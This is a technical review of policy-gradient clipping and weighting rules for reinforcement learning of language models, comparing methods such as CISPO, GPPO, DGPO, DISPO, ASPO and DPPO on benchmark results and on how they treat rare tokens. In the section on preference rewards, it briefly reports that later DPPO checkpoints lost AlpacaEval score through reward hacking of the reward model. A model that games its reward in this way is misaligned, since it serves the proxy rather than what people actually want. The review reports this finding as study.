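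CARM, Zhang and colleagues' method, averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, so increases and decreases in token probability cannot cancel out. In one batch of 1,024 responses, a geometric-mean mask with a threshold of 1.005 would have rejected 669, and CARM with a threshold of 1.02 would have rejected 863. Zhang and colleagues added each mask to clipped GRPO, and the table shows the resulting average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

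| Mask | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Trust Region Masking | 54.8% | 66.9% |
| geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% |

Trust Region Masking rejected more responses than CARM but scored lower, so which responses a method rejects matters as well as how many. The scores measure average attempts and do not show whether the discarded responses contained unusual solutions.

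According to Zhang and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a geometric-mean mask that removed only responses with negative advantages. Such a mask can keep rare tokens in bad responses from being pushed down, without discarding any good response. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with masks on both tokens and responses. A few extreme tokens can distort an update even when the response's overall score is moderate, which *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives as a reason for combining the two.

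### Units between a token and a response

Several methods try to keep GSPO's stability without letting a few tokens determine whether thousands of others are clipped. *SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each response at line breaks and computes one geometric-mean ratio per piece. The paper argues that a few extreme tokens can make GSPO discard a whole response, or can be averaged out and escape clipping. In the paper's own GSPO runs, the clipped share was often near zero. Clipping limits as wide as those used for single-token ratios would explain that, and SSPO's own limits are about that wide.

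SSPO widens the clipping limits for a piece of the response as the piece's average entropy rises. For the smaller of its two models, an average entropy of 0.3 gives limits of 0.7 and 1.3. The probability of one token in a 20-token piece could then rise about 190-fold before the piece lost its gradient, so the limits barely constrain a rare token. When such a piece is clipped, only its 20 tokens lose their gradient.

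For that 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching from GSPO to one ratio per piece raised the average over five benchmarks from 44.4% to 45.5%, and the entropy-based limits raised it to 46.7%. Almost all of the first gain came from about four extra problems on an 83-problem test. The researchers also chose the checkpoint with the best benchmark scores, which makes small differences less reliable.

In *HISPO*, Lai-Dang and Shin (2026) split the response into segments at entropy peaks, on the grounds that a long solution has distinct phases such as set-up, derivation and revision. The method also gives more weight to segments with higher entropy. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it achieved a higher pass@8 than GRPO, GSPO and a DAPO variant on all six mathematics benchmarks. They caution that this does not prove the segments caused the gain, and their model also wrote longer responses than the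 others.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu et al., 2026) mixes the token ratio and the response ratio after clipping each within its own limits. With equal weights, a rare token from a good response that has passed its own limit still keeps about half its gradient, as long as the response ratio is within its limits. A second version gives the token ratio more weight where entropy is high. This is meant to support exploration, but a rare token past its limit then keeps the least gradient where the model is most uncertain. On seven benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% with the equal mix, 44.3% with the entropy-based mix and 39.3% with GSPO.

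*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* limits each token separately but adds a running budget for policy change. Changes at earlier positions reduce the change allowed at later ones, and early positions count more heavily. A token that exceeds the remaining budget loses its gradient, but the rest of the response stays in the update.

The Qwen team later acknowledged that clipping can discard whole responses. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace the hard limit with a smooth weight for each token, which is greatest at a ratio of 1 and shrinks as the ratio moves away. A few extreme tokens then lose influence while the others still contribute to training. They argue that this behaves much like a response-level rule in most cases, because the variance of token log-ratios within a response was typically below 0.02. However,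 the variance can be this low even when one rare token's probability changes greatly. In a 1,000-token response, one token that becomes 55 times as likely adds only 0.016 to the variance.

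## What happens when the weight is capped but the gradient is kept?

Stop-gradient clipping caps a token's weight at a fixed size, so a token beyond the cap keeps contributing to every update, whereas a smooth weight shrinks towards zero as the token's ratio moves away from 1. The best-known version of stop-gradient clipping is CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), which MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on its reasoning model.

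### Why MiniMax dropped the ordinary clip

In MiniMax's first experiments, GRPO trained the model poorly and did little to bring out long reasoning. After a series of ablations, the team attributed this to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a fork in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios tended to rise sharply and pass the upper limit after the first update, so clipping removed these words from later updates in the same round.

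Each round of sampling supplied data for 16 updates, so a token clipped after the first update could miss the other 15. If the software splits the rollouts into 16 parts and uses each part once, a token can lose its gradient before it contributes to any update. For example, the update on the first part may make "Wait" more likely in many contexts, and a "Wait" in a later part is then clipped before it is used.

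Clip-higher was less effective in this set-up. This is plausible with so many updates per round, because if a token's log-ratio rises steadily, its ratio reaches 1.28 after only about 35% more updates than it needs to reach 1.2.

The problem was especially pronounced in MiniMax's own architecture, which mixes standard attention layers with layers that need less computation. MiniMax also found a numerical mismatch between its training and inference software that kept the reward from growing. The mismatch may have worsened the clipping of rare tokens.

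### The objective and its gradient

CISPO starts from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and maximises the average over all sampled tokens of

sg( clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) × A × log π,

where π is the token's current probability. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the expression inside it as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If c is the clipped ratio, the token's gradient is

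c × A × ∇log π.

When clipping makes the ratio constant, PPO's formula has no gradient. CISPO still has one, because its gradient comes from log π and the ratio only scales it.

MiniMax set ε_low so large that the weight had no floor, and tuned only the cap, 1 + ε_high. Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report in *DISPO* that the company did not release the value of ε_high. *MiniMax-M1* also describes a general form that multiplies each token's contribution by 0 or 1. Setting this multiplier to 0 exactly where PPO would remove the gradient gives the ordinary clip, so capping the weight and dropping the token are separate choices.

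MiniMax tested CISPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-32B on the mathematics problems released with *DAPO*. On the 2024 AIME, CISPO scored higher than both GRPO and DAPO after the same number of training steps, and it matched DAPO's performance in half the steps. The comparison with DAPO is more informative because CISPO borrowed DAPO's prompt filtering, length penalty and equal weighting of tokens, so the two methods differ mainly in how they clip. However, these results cover only one base model and one exam with 30 problems.

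### Four rare tokens under GRPO and CISPO

The table compares GRPO and CISPO on four tokens that each had a probability of 0.01 at sampling. GRPO has limits of 0.8 and 1.2. CISPO has no floor, and its cap is also 1.2 to keep the comparison simple. A weight of 1 gives an update of ordinary strength.

| Token | Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | GRPO weight | CISPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
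| pushed up, inside the cap | +1 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| pushed up, beyond the cap | +1 | 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| pushed down slightly | −1 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pushed down far | −1 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

CISPO differs from ratio clipping only for tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. It keeps raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, at slightly more than ordinary strength. It also keeps lowering the probability of tokens with a negative advantage, but each update is weaker than the last because the weight equals the ratio, which shrinks as the probability falls.

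These differences add up over a whole round. In the earlier example with a single rival token, one push with ηA = 0.1 raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0122, after which GRPO stops pushing. With CISPO, 16 such pushes in a row would raise it to about 0.25. Without a cap, the weight would grow with the ratio, and the probability would pass 0.6 on the seventh push. If all 16 pushes go down instead, GRPO stops at about 0.0070, while CISPO reaches about 0.0023. The step size is only illustrative, and in a real run the pushes on one token seldom all go in the same direction.

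CISPO's weight also doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage. Under GRPO, clipping cancels pushes in one direction only, which is why entropy drifted even when rewards were random. Under CISPO, upward and downward pushes on a token with a given ratio have the same weight, so random rewards should cancel out to a first approximation. This prediction comes from the formula and doesn't cover the fall in entropy that real rewards cause. In the runs by Karaman and colleagues, entropy fell throughout training with CISPO but rose with DAPO, so keeping every token's gradient is evidently not enough to keep a policy varied.

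### GPPO: faster learning from bad responses

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, share MiniMax's concern about rare tokens. They also object that the lower limit slows learning, because once a token in a bad response has passed it, the model must produce similar bad responses again before training can reduce the token's probability further.

GPPO (gradient-preserving clipping policy optimisation) keeps PPO's formula but replaces the constant limits. For example, it replaces 1.2 with 1.2 × r / sg(r), where r is the probability ratio and sg (stop-gradient) treats r as a constant during differentiation. The fraction always equals 1, so the objective's value doesn't change. But the numerator still has a gradient, so the token gets a weight of exactly 1.2. At the lower limit, the same substitution gives a weight of 0.8.

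The next table shows the weights for tokens that have moved beyond a limit. It includes CISPO with a floor of 0.8 because other research groups have tested that version.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | CISPO, no floor | CISPO, floor of 0.8 | GPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

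Su and colleagues defend GPPO as the more pessimistic method because it does not cap the weight on disfavoured tokens. A disfavoured token that has tripled in probability gets a weight of 3, compared with 1.2 under CISPO. They also point out that GPPO gives less weight to favoured tokens whose probability has fallen, but this contrast assumes a lower limit on CISPO's weights that MiniMax did not use. The other difference from MiniMax's version is in the last row, where GPPO pushes down the token whose probability has fallen four times as hard.

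GPPO's weights depend on the sign of the advantage, and beyond either limit the downward weight is larger than the upward one. For tokens that have risen past the upper limit, the downward weight is 3 and the upward weight is 1.2. For tokens that have fallen past the lower limit, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Random rewards would therefore make both kinds of token less likely on average. Most tokens that move this far are rare, so we can infer from these weights that GPPO should make a policy more predictable even when the reward carries no information.

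Su and colleagues compared three methods on an early checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO did notably better than clip-higher on the 2024 AIME. GPPO did better than CISPO, with steadier scores, on both the AIME and a programming benchmark. The overall size of the gradient mostly stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 for all three methods, so restoring the gradients that clipping removes didn't destabilise these runs.

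The finished model's gains are weaker evidence for GPPO because its training also included a term that made the model imitate its own correct answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 75.6% to 83.2% during reinforcement learning. In a separate test with GRPO, adding the imitation term raised scores by 1.2 points on the 2024 exam and 2.4 points on the 2025 exam.

### What happens as a probability approaches zero?

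The weight in GPPO's last row stays at 0.8 however unlikely the token becomes. In *From log π to π* (2026), Fu, Lin and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, consider this a basic flaw. They argue that reinforcement learning is about changing probabilities, so one should judge an update by its weight on ∇π, the gradient of the probability, rather than on ∇log π.

Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, a weight of F on the log-probability gradient is a weight of F/π on the probability gradient. If a token had a probability of 0.01 at sampling and F is the ratio, then F/π is 1/0.01 = 100, whatever the current probability. If F instead stays at 0.8, F/π grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, reaching 400 at a probability of 0.002 and 8,000 at 0.0001.

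This argument applies to GPPO and to CISPO with a floor, the version Fu and colleagues tested. It does not apply to MiniMax's version, where the weight falls with the probability and F/π stays at 100.

Even with a floor, the push on the token's own logit stays bounded, because it is proportional to 1 − π and levels off as the probability approaches zero. But the floor also means that nothing slows the token's fall. In the example with 16 downward pushes, each push beyond the lower limit would cut the probability by about 15%, and the token would end near 0.0008 instead of 0.0023. Over many updates, this could remove rare tokens that appeared in bad responses only by accident.

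Fu and colleagues' own method, DGPO (decoupled gradient policy optimisation), changes the weight in the two cases where GRPO would remove the gradient:

- for a disfavoured token below the lower limit, the weight is r^(n+1) / 0.8^n;
- for a favoured token above the upper limit, it is 1.2^(1/m) × r^(1 − 1/m).

The whole numbers n and m control how fast DGPO's weights change. With n = 1 and m = 2, DGPO gives a disfavoured token at r = 0.2 a weight of 0.05, a quarter of what MiniMax's CISPO gives it, so rare tokens that have fallen are pushed down less. A favoured token at r = 3 gets about 1.9, compared with 1.2 under CISPO or GPPO, so rare tokens that have risen are reinforced more.

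The group used 16 updates per round to train models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the two smaller models, CISPO, GPPO and a GPPO variant with a floor of 0.6 all collapsed, while DGPO remained stable. GPPO and DGPO differ only in the two cases listed above. DGPO gives more weight than GPPO to favoured tokens that have risen, so GPPO's floor for disfavoured tokens is the most likely cause of its collapse. The cause of CISPO's collapse is less certain because CISPO also capped the push on disfavoured tokens that had risen.

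In the final batch of training data, the tokens beyond both limits mostly had low probability, so these rules act mainly on rare tokens. DGPO's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 3 to 4 points higher than GRPO's at each model size. However, the researchers used a single random seed and compared settings of n and m on the 2025 AIME, one of the six benchmarks.

### DISPO: different caps for right and wrong answers

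CISPO applies the same cap and floor to correct and incorrect responses. Karaman and colleagues suspected that the best limits differ between the two, so their method, DISPO, sets a cap and a floor for each. They tested each of these four bounds on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. For the first three rows of the table, they trained on correct responses only and started from a weight fixed at 1. For the last two, they started from the full method and restricted one bound.

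| Tokens affected | Change to the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| favoured, risen | may rise to 1.28 | faster learning, gradual rise in entropy |
| favoured, risen | may rise to 11 | quicker rise in entropy, lower peak accuracy, earlier decline |
| favoured, fallen | may fall to 0.8 or to 0 | falling entropy, modest gain in accuracy |
| disfavoured, risen | may no longer exceed 1 | repetitive text and sudden collapse |
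| disfavoured, fallen | may no longer drop below 1 | responses shrink towards zero length, and accuracy collapses |

The last row, from a different model and laboratory, also supports the case against a floor on the weight. If the weight can't shrink, training keeps penalizing tokens that are already unlikely, and the model ends up writing almost nothing.

The collapse into repetition shows that a cap can also do harm. Karaman and colleagues' explanation is that a highly probable token has a weak gradient, so the model can't unlearn it without extra weight. But the ratio can be large only if the token's probability was low at sampling. A ratio of 3, for example, requires a sampling probability of one third or less. The cap therefore most reduces the weight of tokens that were fairly unlikely at sampling and have since become much more probable, despite appearing in bad responses.

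In the final version of DISPO, weights range from 0.8 to 11 in correct responses and from 0 to 101 in incorrect ones. DISPO scored 61.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 55.4% for CISPO. CISPO also had a range of 0 to 101 in these experiments, because tighter ranges made it collapse. A range that wide is almost the same as no cap, so the CISPO results may not carry over to MiniMax's version.

### ASPO: should the ratio be a weight at all?

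The methods above let a token's weight rise with its ratio, at least up to a point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, argue that this is backwards for good responses. Tokens whose probability has already risen get extra weight, which raises it further, while tokens whose probability has fallen get less weight, although they need a larger increase. In their example, the probability of a token in a good response has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, so its update has only a ninth of the ordinary strength.

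The complaint about risen tokens is weak against GRPO, because the clip stops pushing a token up once its ratio reaches 1.2, so the excess weight is at most 20%. It is stronger against CISPO with a high cap. The complaint about fallen tokens applies to both methods, and it matters for rare tokens because updates elsewhere in the model change rare tokens' ratios most easily.

ASPO (asymmetric importance sampling policy optimisation) inverts the ratio for favoured tokens, so a token whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.004 gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 0.4. A stop-gradient cap limits extreme weights; without it, the gradient spiked sharply. ASPO still removes the gradient from favoured tokens whose ratio is above the upper limit. It therefore helps rare tokens whose probability other updates have lowered, but not tokens whose probability is rising, such as the "Wait" and "Aha" that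 concerned MiniMax.

Wang and colleagues tested the argument in steps on a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights inside the clipping limits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, token ratios | 61.6% |
| all weights set to 1 | 63.5% |
| in good responses, the average ratio of the response | 64.0% |
| ASPO, inverted ratios in good responses | 65.0% |

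More than half of ASPO's gain came from no longer weighting tokens by their own ratios, without inverting those ratios. Yao and colleagues also found that GRPO works almost as well without its weights as long as it keeps the clip. Inversion added another point, which could easily be noise. ASPO didn't increase the share of AIME problems that this model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which stayed at 83.3% for 2024 and 70.0% for 2025. In a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the 2024 share from 80.0% to 90.0% (three problems) and the 2025 share from 73.3% to 80.0% (two problems).

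The theory behind ASPO is weaker than the experiments. Even when all the tokens in a response share one advantage, the update still needs a correction for old samples if the policy has changed. Wang and colleagues reason instead that the ratio no longer makes this correction and only distributes credit. Inverting the ratio moves the update further from the exact correction, so any benefit must come from steadier training.

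### Does the cap still hold rare tokens back?

One objection to CISPO is that the cap removes the largest share of weight from the rare tokens it is meant to help, because they have the largest ratios. If a favoured token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, its importance-sampling weight is 5, and a cap of 1.2 leaves 24% of that. On average, the token then affects the update as if the current policy chose it 1.2% of the time instead of 5%. *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that capping the weight makes the gradient slightly biased.

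For favoured tokens, the objection is correct but matters little in practice. The alternative is usually GRPO, which would give a capped token a weight of zero. With a cap above 1, a token that has become more likely still gets at least an ordinary push, so its growth continues but stops accelerating. Extra weight isn't clearly useful either. In Karaman and colleagues' test on correct responses, a cap of 1.28 led to a higher peak accuracy than a cap of 11. That test measured accuracy, though, and a higher cap might still preserve more unusual responses.

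The objection is more serious for disfavoured tokens. If a rare token has tripled in probability and then appears in a bad response, GRPO pushes it down with a weight of 3, while CISPO with a cap of 1.2 uses a weight of only 1.2. The cap therefore slows the correction of an unwanted token that is becoming common, which GRPO's clip would not do.

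## Which variants do best in direct comparisons, and why do the verdicts differ?

In MiniMax's own test, capping a token's weight worked better than clipping its ratio. In later comparisons, capped weights came first in one large study and last in another, and training collapsed with them in a third. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the systems produced their rollouts.

### A test in which every problem is solvable

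Qi and colleagues compared several rules by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that it could already solve in at least some attempts. A stable method should therefore reach 100% accuracy on these problems, which makes failure easy to recognise. In each round, the model wrote 8 responses to each of 64 problems, and the system made four updates before sampling again. The researchers chose to train in bfloat16 because its coarse rounding exposes differences in stability.

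Training collapsed with unclipped token ratios and with CISPO at a cap of 3. In both cases, the mismatch between the sampling and training software grew before the collapse. DPPO, which limits the change in probability instead of the ratio, kept the mismatch low and reached a nearly perfect reward.

The cap made training less stable. CISPO collapsed earlier than the unclipped method, and the same cap hastened the collapse of MiniRL, which uses ratio clipping. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the cap reducing the weight of rare tokens, but they did not test this explanation. In their larger runs, they capped every method's weights at 5 and DPPO remained stable, so a cap isn't harmful in every setting.

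### Which updates did the damage?

The group traced the instability to the small share of updates that push down tokens whose probability has already fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. The reward became more erratic as that share rose. The researchers suspect that penalising high-probability tokens damages knowledge the model relies on.

None of these tokens was rare when sampled, since a probability can fall by 0.5 only if it starts at 0.5 or higher. Their ratios are at most 0.5, so a cap that applies only above 3 cannot affect them. An ordinary lower limit of 0.8 would block all of these updates, provided the system measures the ratio relative to the policy that sampled the data.

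Many systems instead measure the change in a token's probability from a value recomputed with the training software. MiniRL does this, and its training collapsed. With recomputed probabilities, blocking the harmful updates also failed to stabilise training, and DPPO collapsed. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities also saves about 25% of the training compute, because it skips the recomputation.

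### Larger runs and preference rewards

The group then ran five larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems. One used a dense model with 8 billion parameters and four updates per round. The other four used mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters and eight updates per round. DPPO finished ahead of GRPO with clip-higher in all five. CISPO collapsed suddenly in one of the mixture-of-experts runs, and its scores tended to decline in the dense run.

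Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain DPPO's lead over GRPO. In a separate test on the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO gave similar results with thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on the change in probability. GRPO's results varied more with its upper clipping limit, and every DPPO setting tested beat every GRPO setting.

DPPO also learned faster than GRPO when the reward came from a model trained on preferences. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the reward after 150 steps was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO.

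DPPO learned faster, and its reward had risen to 70.3 by step 450, but its later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, a drop that Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. GRPO's reward at step 450 was 45.2, below DPPO's at step 150, so the comparison can't show which method would exploit the reward model more at the same reward.

### The evidence for capped weights

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the most extensive evidence for CISPO. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each method they fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems:

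accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fit separates methods that reach a higher ceiling from methods that only approach the same ceiling with less compute.

CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than clip-higher, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. But the gap almost vanished in the group's final recipe, ScaleRL, where replacing CISPO with clip-higher in a 16,000 GPU-hour run left the ceiling within the error margin of 0.02. Clip-higher was still less efficient, with a steepness of 1.77 compared with 2.01 for CISPO.

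Numerical precision probably explains part of the change. ScaleRL computes logits in 32-bit precision, which alone had raised the ceiling of an earlier baseline from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues found that this greatly helped methods with ratio clipping but made little difference to ScaleRL with CISPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. Their ratio includes the mismatch between the two programs, so clip-higher may have done badly in the first comparison partly because this noise triggered clipping.

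CISPO was also easier to tune. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same performance, whereas changing the upper limit in clip-higher changed the maximum performance. GSPO needed an upper limit of about 1.005 instead of the original 1.0004. With the looser limit, one token in a 1,000-token response could become about 147 times as likely before clipping, compared with 1.5 times under the original. GSPO training also diverged several times. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for the mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Scout.

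ScaleRL, which uses CISPO, remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours on the smaller model and was also stable when training Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. A long run or a mixture-of-experts model is therefore not enough by itself to make CISPO collapse.

### Old samplers and imprecise samplers

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effects of old rollouts and numerical mismatch separately. They applied each rule to the same basic algorithm, with one update per batch. In one setting they made the rollouts old by refreshing the sampler only every 64 updates. In others they created numerical mismatch by adding random noise to the sampler's weights or by quantising it, which means storing and processing its numbers with fewer bits.

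Marek and Ryabinin first trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. Training with either symmetric clipping or clip-higher was stable with the old sampler but collapsed with the quantised and noisy ones. They point out that the clip was designed for ratios produced by changes in the policy, and that numerical error does not resemble such changes.

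Capped weights tolerated numerical error better than the other established rules. In a 30-billion-parameter model with a severely quantised sampler, a cap of 2 gave 12% accuracy on the training problems, while the others ended below 5%. The choice of rule mattered little with mild quantisation, where even a method with no correction reached 58%.

DPPO did worse than capped weights in the tests with random noise. With the least noise, DPPO collapsed at about step 160, while capped weights did not collapse. With more noise, DPPO collapsed at about step 80 and capped weights at about step 180. With the most noise, DPPO collapsed at about step 20 and capped weights at about step 40. DPPO had no cap on its weights here, unlike in Qi's larger runs, so a few large ratios may have dominated its updates.

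Marek and Ryabinin trace the collapses to a bias they call drift. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the updates for each token should cancel out on average. They do so only when the sampler and the training software assign tokens the same probabilities. Otherwise, the average update moves the trained model towards the sampler. The sampler then copies the new weights and adds its own error again, so the bias builds up.

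This example applies their formula to a context with two possible tokens. The training software gives the rare token a probability of 0.10, but the sampler gives it 0.02.

| Rule | Weight on the rare token | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 1 | −0.080 |
| full ratio, or DPPO with a threshold of 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| ratio capped at 2 | 2 | −0.054 |
| symmetric clipping | 0 | −0.090 |

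The full ratio removes the drift, but a weight of 5 on a token that appears in 2% of samples makes individual updates noisy. A cap reduces this noise but brings back some of the drift. That trade-off could explain why caps help in some experiments and hurt in others. With symmetric clipping, the drift against this rare token is slightly worse than with no correction, because the clip removes the updates that raise the token's probability and keeps those that favour the competing token.

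Marek and Ryabinin's own method, score centering, subtracts the average push directly. It reached 30% in the test where capped weights reached 12%. With the old sampler, it worked best when combined with capped or masked ratios.

### Games, shopping and software tasks

Bai, Ye and colleagues compared the main kinds of rule on multi-turn tasks in *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each task with three seeds and refreshed the sampler every 64 updates. Their own method, RSC, combines score centering with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the policy that sampled the data. The table gives mean final scores as percentages, except for the survival games Crafter and Craftax, which use their own scales.

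| Task | Uncapped ratios | Token cap of 5 (CISPO) | Mask on whole responses | Ratio clipping | RSC with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 40.94 | 0.00 | 47.25 | 74.81 | 74.80 |
| TextWorld (cooking game) | 21.77 | 19.77 | 96.95 | 99.73 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 6.43 | 0.00 | 7.02 | 9.36 | 14.04 |
| BabyAI (navigation) | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 18.06 |
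| Crafter | 1.02 | 0.57 | 1.93 | 9.34 | 14.21 |
| Craftax | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 4.04 | 4.71 |

Among the four established rules, ratio clipping had the highest mean on every task and the token cap had the lowest. Some gaps were small compared with the variation between seeds. On WebShop, the standard deviation was 36 points for uncapped ratios and 41 for the response mask, but only 0.3 for ratio clipping.

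Ratio clipping succeeded here even though it didn't use the starting point Qi recommends. The clip limited change relative to a separately refreshed copy of the model, and an uncapped weight corrected for the gap between that copy and the sampler. No run clipped relative to the sampler, so the comparison can't show which starting point is better when data are this old.

On software engineering tasks, the effect of capping the ratio depended on the learning rate. Bai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on tasks that finished at different times, so the age of the data varied. At a learning rate of one millionth, the model trained without a cap solved 57.1% of a standard set of programming tasks, and the model trained with one solved 52.3%. At twice that rate, the uncapped model's score collapsed to 0.4%, while the capped model scored 51.5%. Each figure comes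 from a single run, but a drop of 57 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

### Why the rankings change

The table compares the main conditions. Data age is the number of updates the model may have received since it generated the rollouts.

| Comparison | Data age | Numerical mismatch | Cap | Result for capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, stability test | under 4 updates | coarse rounding, on purpose | 3 | collapsed |
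| Qi, larger runs | under 4 or 8 | ordinary | 5 | one collapse, other runs less stable than DPPO |
| Khatri | up to 8 | ordinary, later reduced | 4 to 8 | best or tied |
| Marek and Ryabinin, 30-billion-parameter model | fresh | quantised sampler | 2 | best established rule under severe quantisation |
| Bai, six tasks | up to 64 | 8-bit sampler | 5 | lowest mean on every task |

Ratio clipping seems to do better when the data are old, and capped weights seem to do better when there is numerical noise. Clipping worked with a 64-update interval in both studies that tested it. Capped weights did better with a severely quantised sampler, but their advantage over clip-higher nearly disappeared in a recipe with more precise logits. The task also matters. At the same 64-update interval, adding a KL penalty to score centering changed accuracy in mathematics by less than one point but greatly improved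 results on Crafter. Bai and colleagues suggest that old data are more misleading in games because each action changes which choices come next, though the two experiments also used different models.

Qi's stability test does not fit this account well, because CISPO collapsed on fairly fresh data. More updates per round can't be the whole explanation. Khatri and colleagues tested one version of ScaleRL with eight updates per round and another without the precision fix, and both reached about the same ceiling as the full recipe.

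Several conditions may matter more in combination than any one of them does alone. Each of Qi's updates averaged over 128 responses, compared with 768 in Khatri's standard setting, so a few harmful tokens had more influence. Qi's model was also smaller and was trained on the same 1,460 problems again about every 23 rounds. No experiment has varied these conditions together.

Results for mixture-of-experts models also depend on routing. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve on replay, the reuse of recorded sub-networks that Zheng and colleagues needed for GRPO. Its method predicts which sub-networks the model will soon select, and uses those for both sampling and training. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% with GRPO and PR², compared with 28.0% with GRPO and ordinary replay and 30.9% with GSPO. A change in routing can therefore affect results more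 than many of the differences between clipping rules. Qi and colleagues reported CISPO's sudden collapse only in the run without replay, although DPPO without replay still beat the other methods with replay.

Tuning also affects the rankings. Marek and Ryabinin used the default settings for every established rule, including the GSPO limits that Khatri and colleagues had found too tight for their model. Three of the four groups were proposing a new rule, and each found that its own rule did best. Khatri and colleagues combined existing methods, so they had less reason to favour a particular one.

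A short run can miss a difference. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe because the best methods were indistinguishable under mild mismatch within the number of steps they could run. They expect the same problems to appear in longer runs, but did not test this. In Khatri's comparison of complete recipes, the recipe with GRPO became unstable only after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

Comparisons of complete recipes also provide little evidence about clipping itself. Lian, for example, trained models with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on Countdown and got the best overall results from DAPO without its prompt filtering. These algorithms differ in how they calculate advantages and average the loss, as well as in how they clip.

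### What the studies measured about rare tokens and behaviours

Qi and colleagues examined rare tokens most directly. They recorded the probabilities of clipped tokens and lifted the limits for rare ones, but they did this in separate experiments with GRPO and did not compare how CISPO and DPPO affect rare tokens.

Bai and colleagues measured the gradients of tokens that the sampler had given a probability below 0.01. They used two checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 updates apart, and applied each rule to the same responses. Uncapped ratios produced extreme gradients, and score centering made them much smaller, with or without a cap. These gradients show how strongly each rule pushes on rare tokens at one moment, but not whether those tokens became more common over a run.

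None of the studies tracked a rare behaviour. They reported average rewards or average success rates, and a model can improve on these while losing an unusual method that works only occasionally. The closest measure is the Crafter score, a geometric average over the game's achievements, which rises more with progress on a seldom-reached achievement than with equal progress on a common one. Bai and colleagues published only the combined score, so readers can't tell which achievements changed.

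Some of the evaluations also made rare behaviours harder to observe. In the six tasks, the trained model always chose its most probable token. In the AIME tests of Qi's larger runs, the model used a temperature of 0.7, which makes rare tokens less likely, and then sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Under these settings, a token with a probability of 0.01 and a single rival at 0.99 would never appear.

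Khatri and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps but reported only the average success rate. Calculating pass@16 from those answers could show whether CISPO, GSPO and clip-higher differ in how many problems the model solves at least once.

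## How does a rare behaviour, as opposed to a rare token, grow or die out during training?

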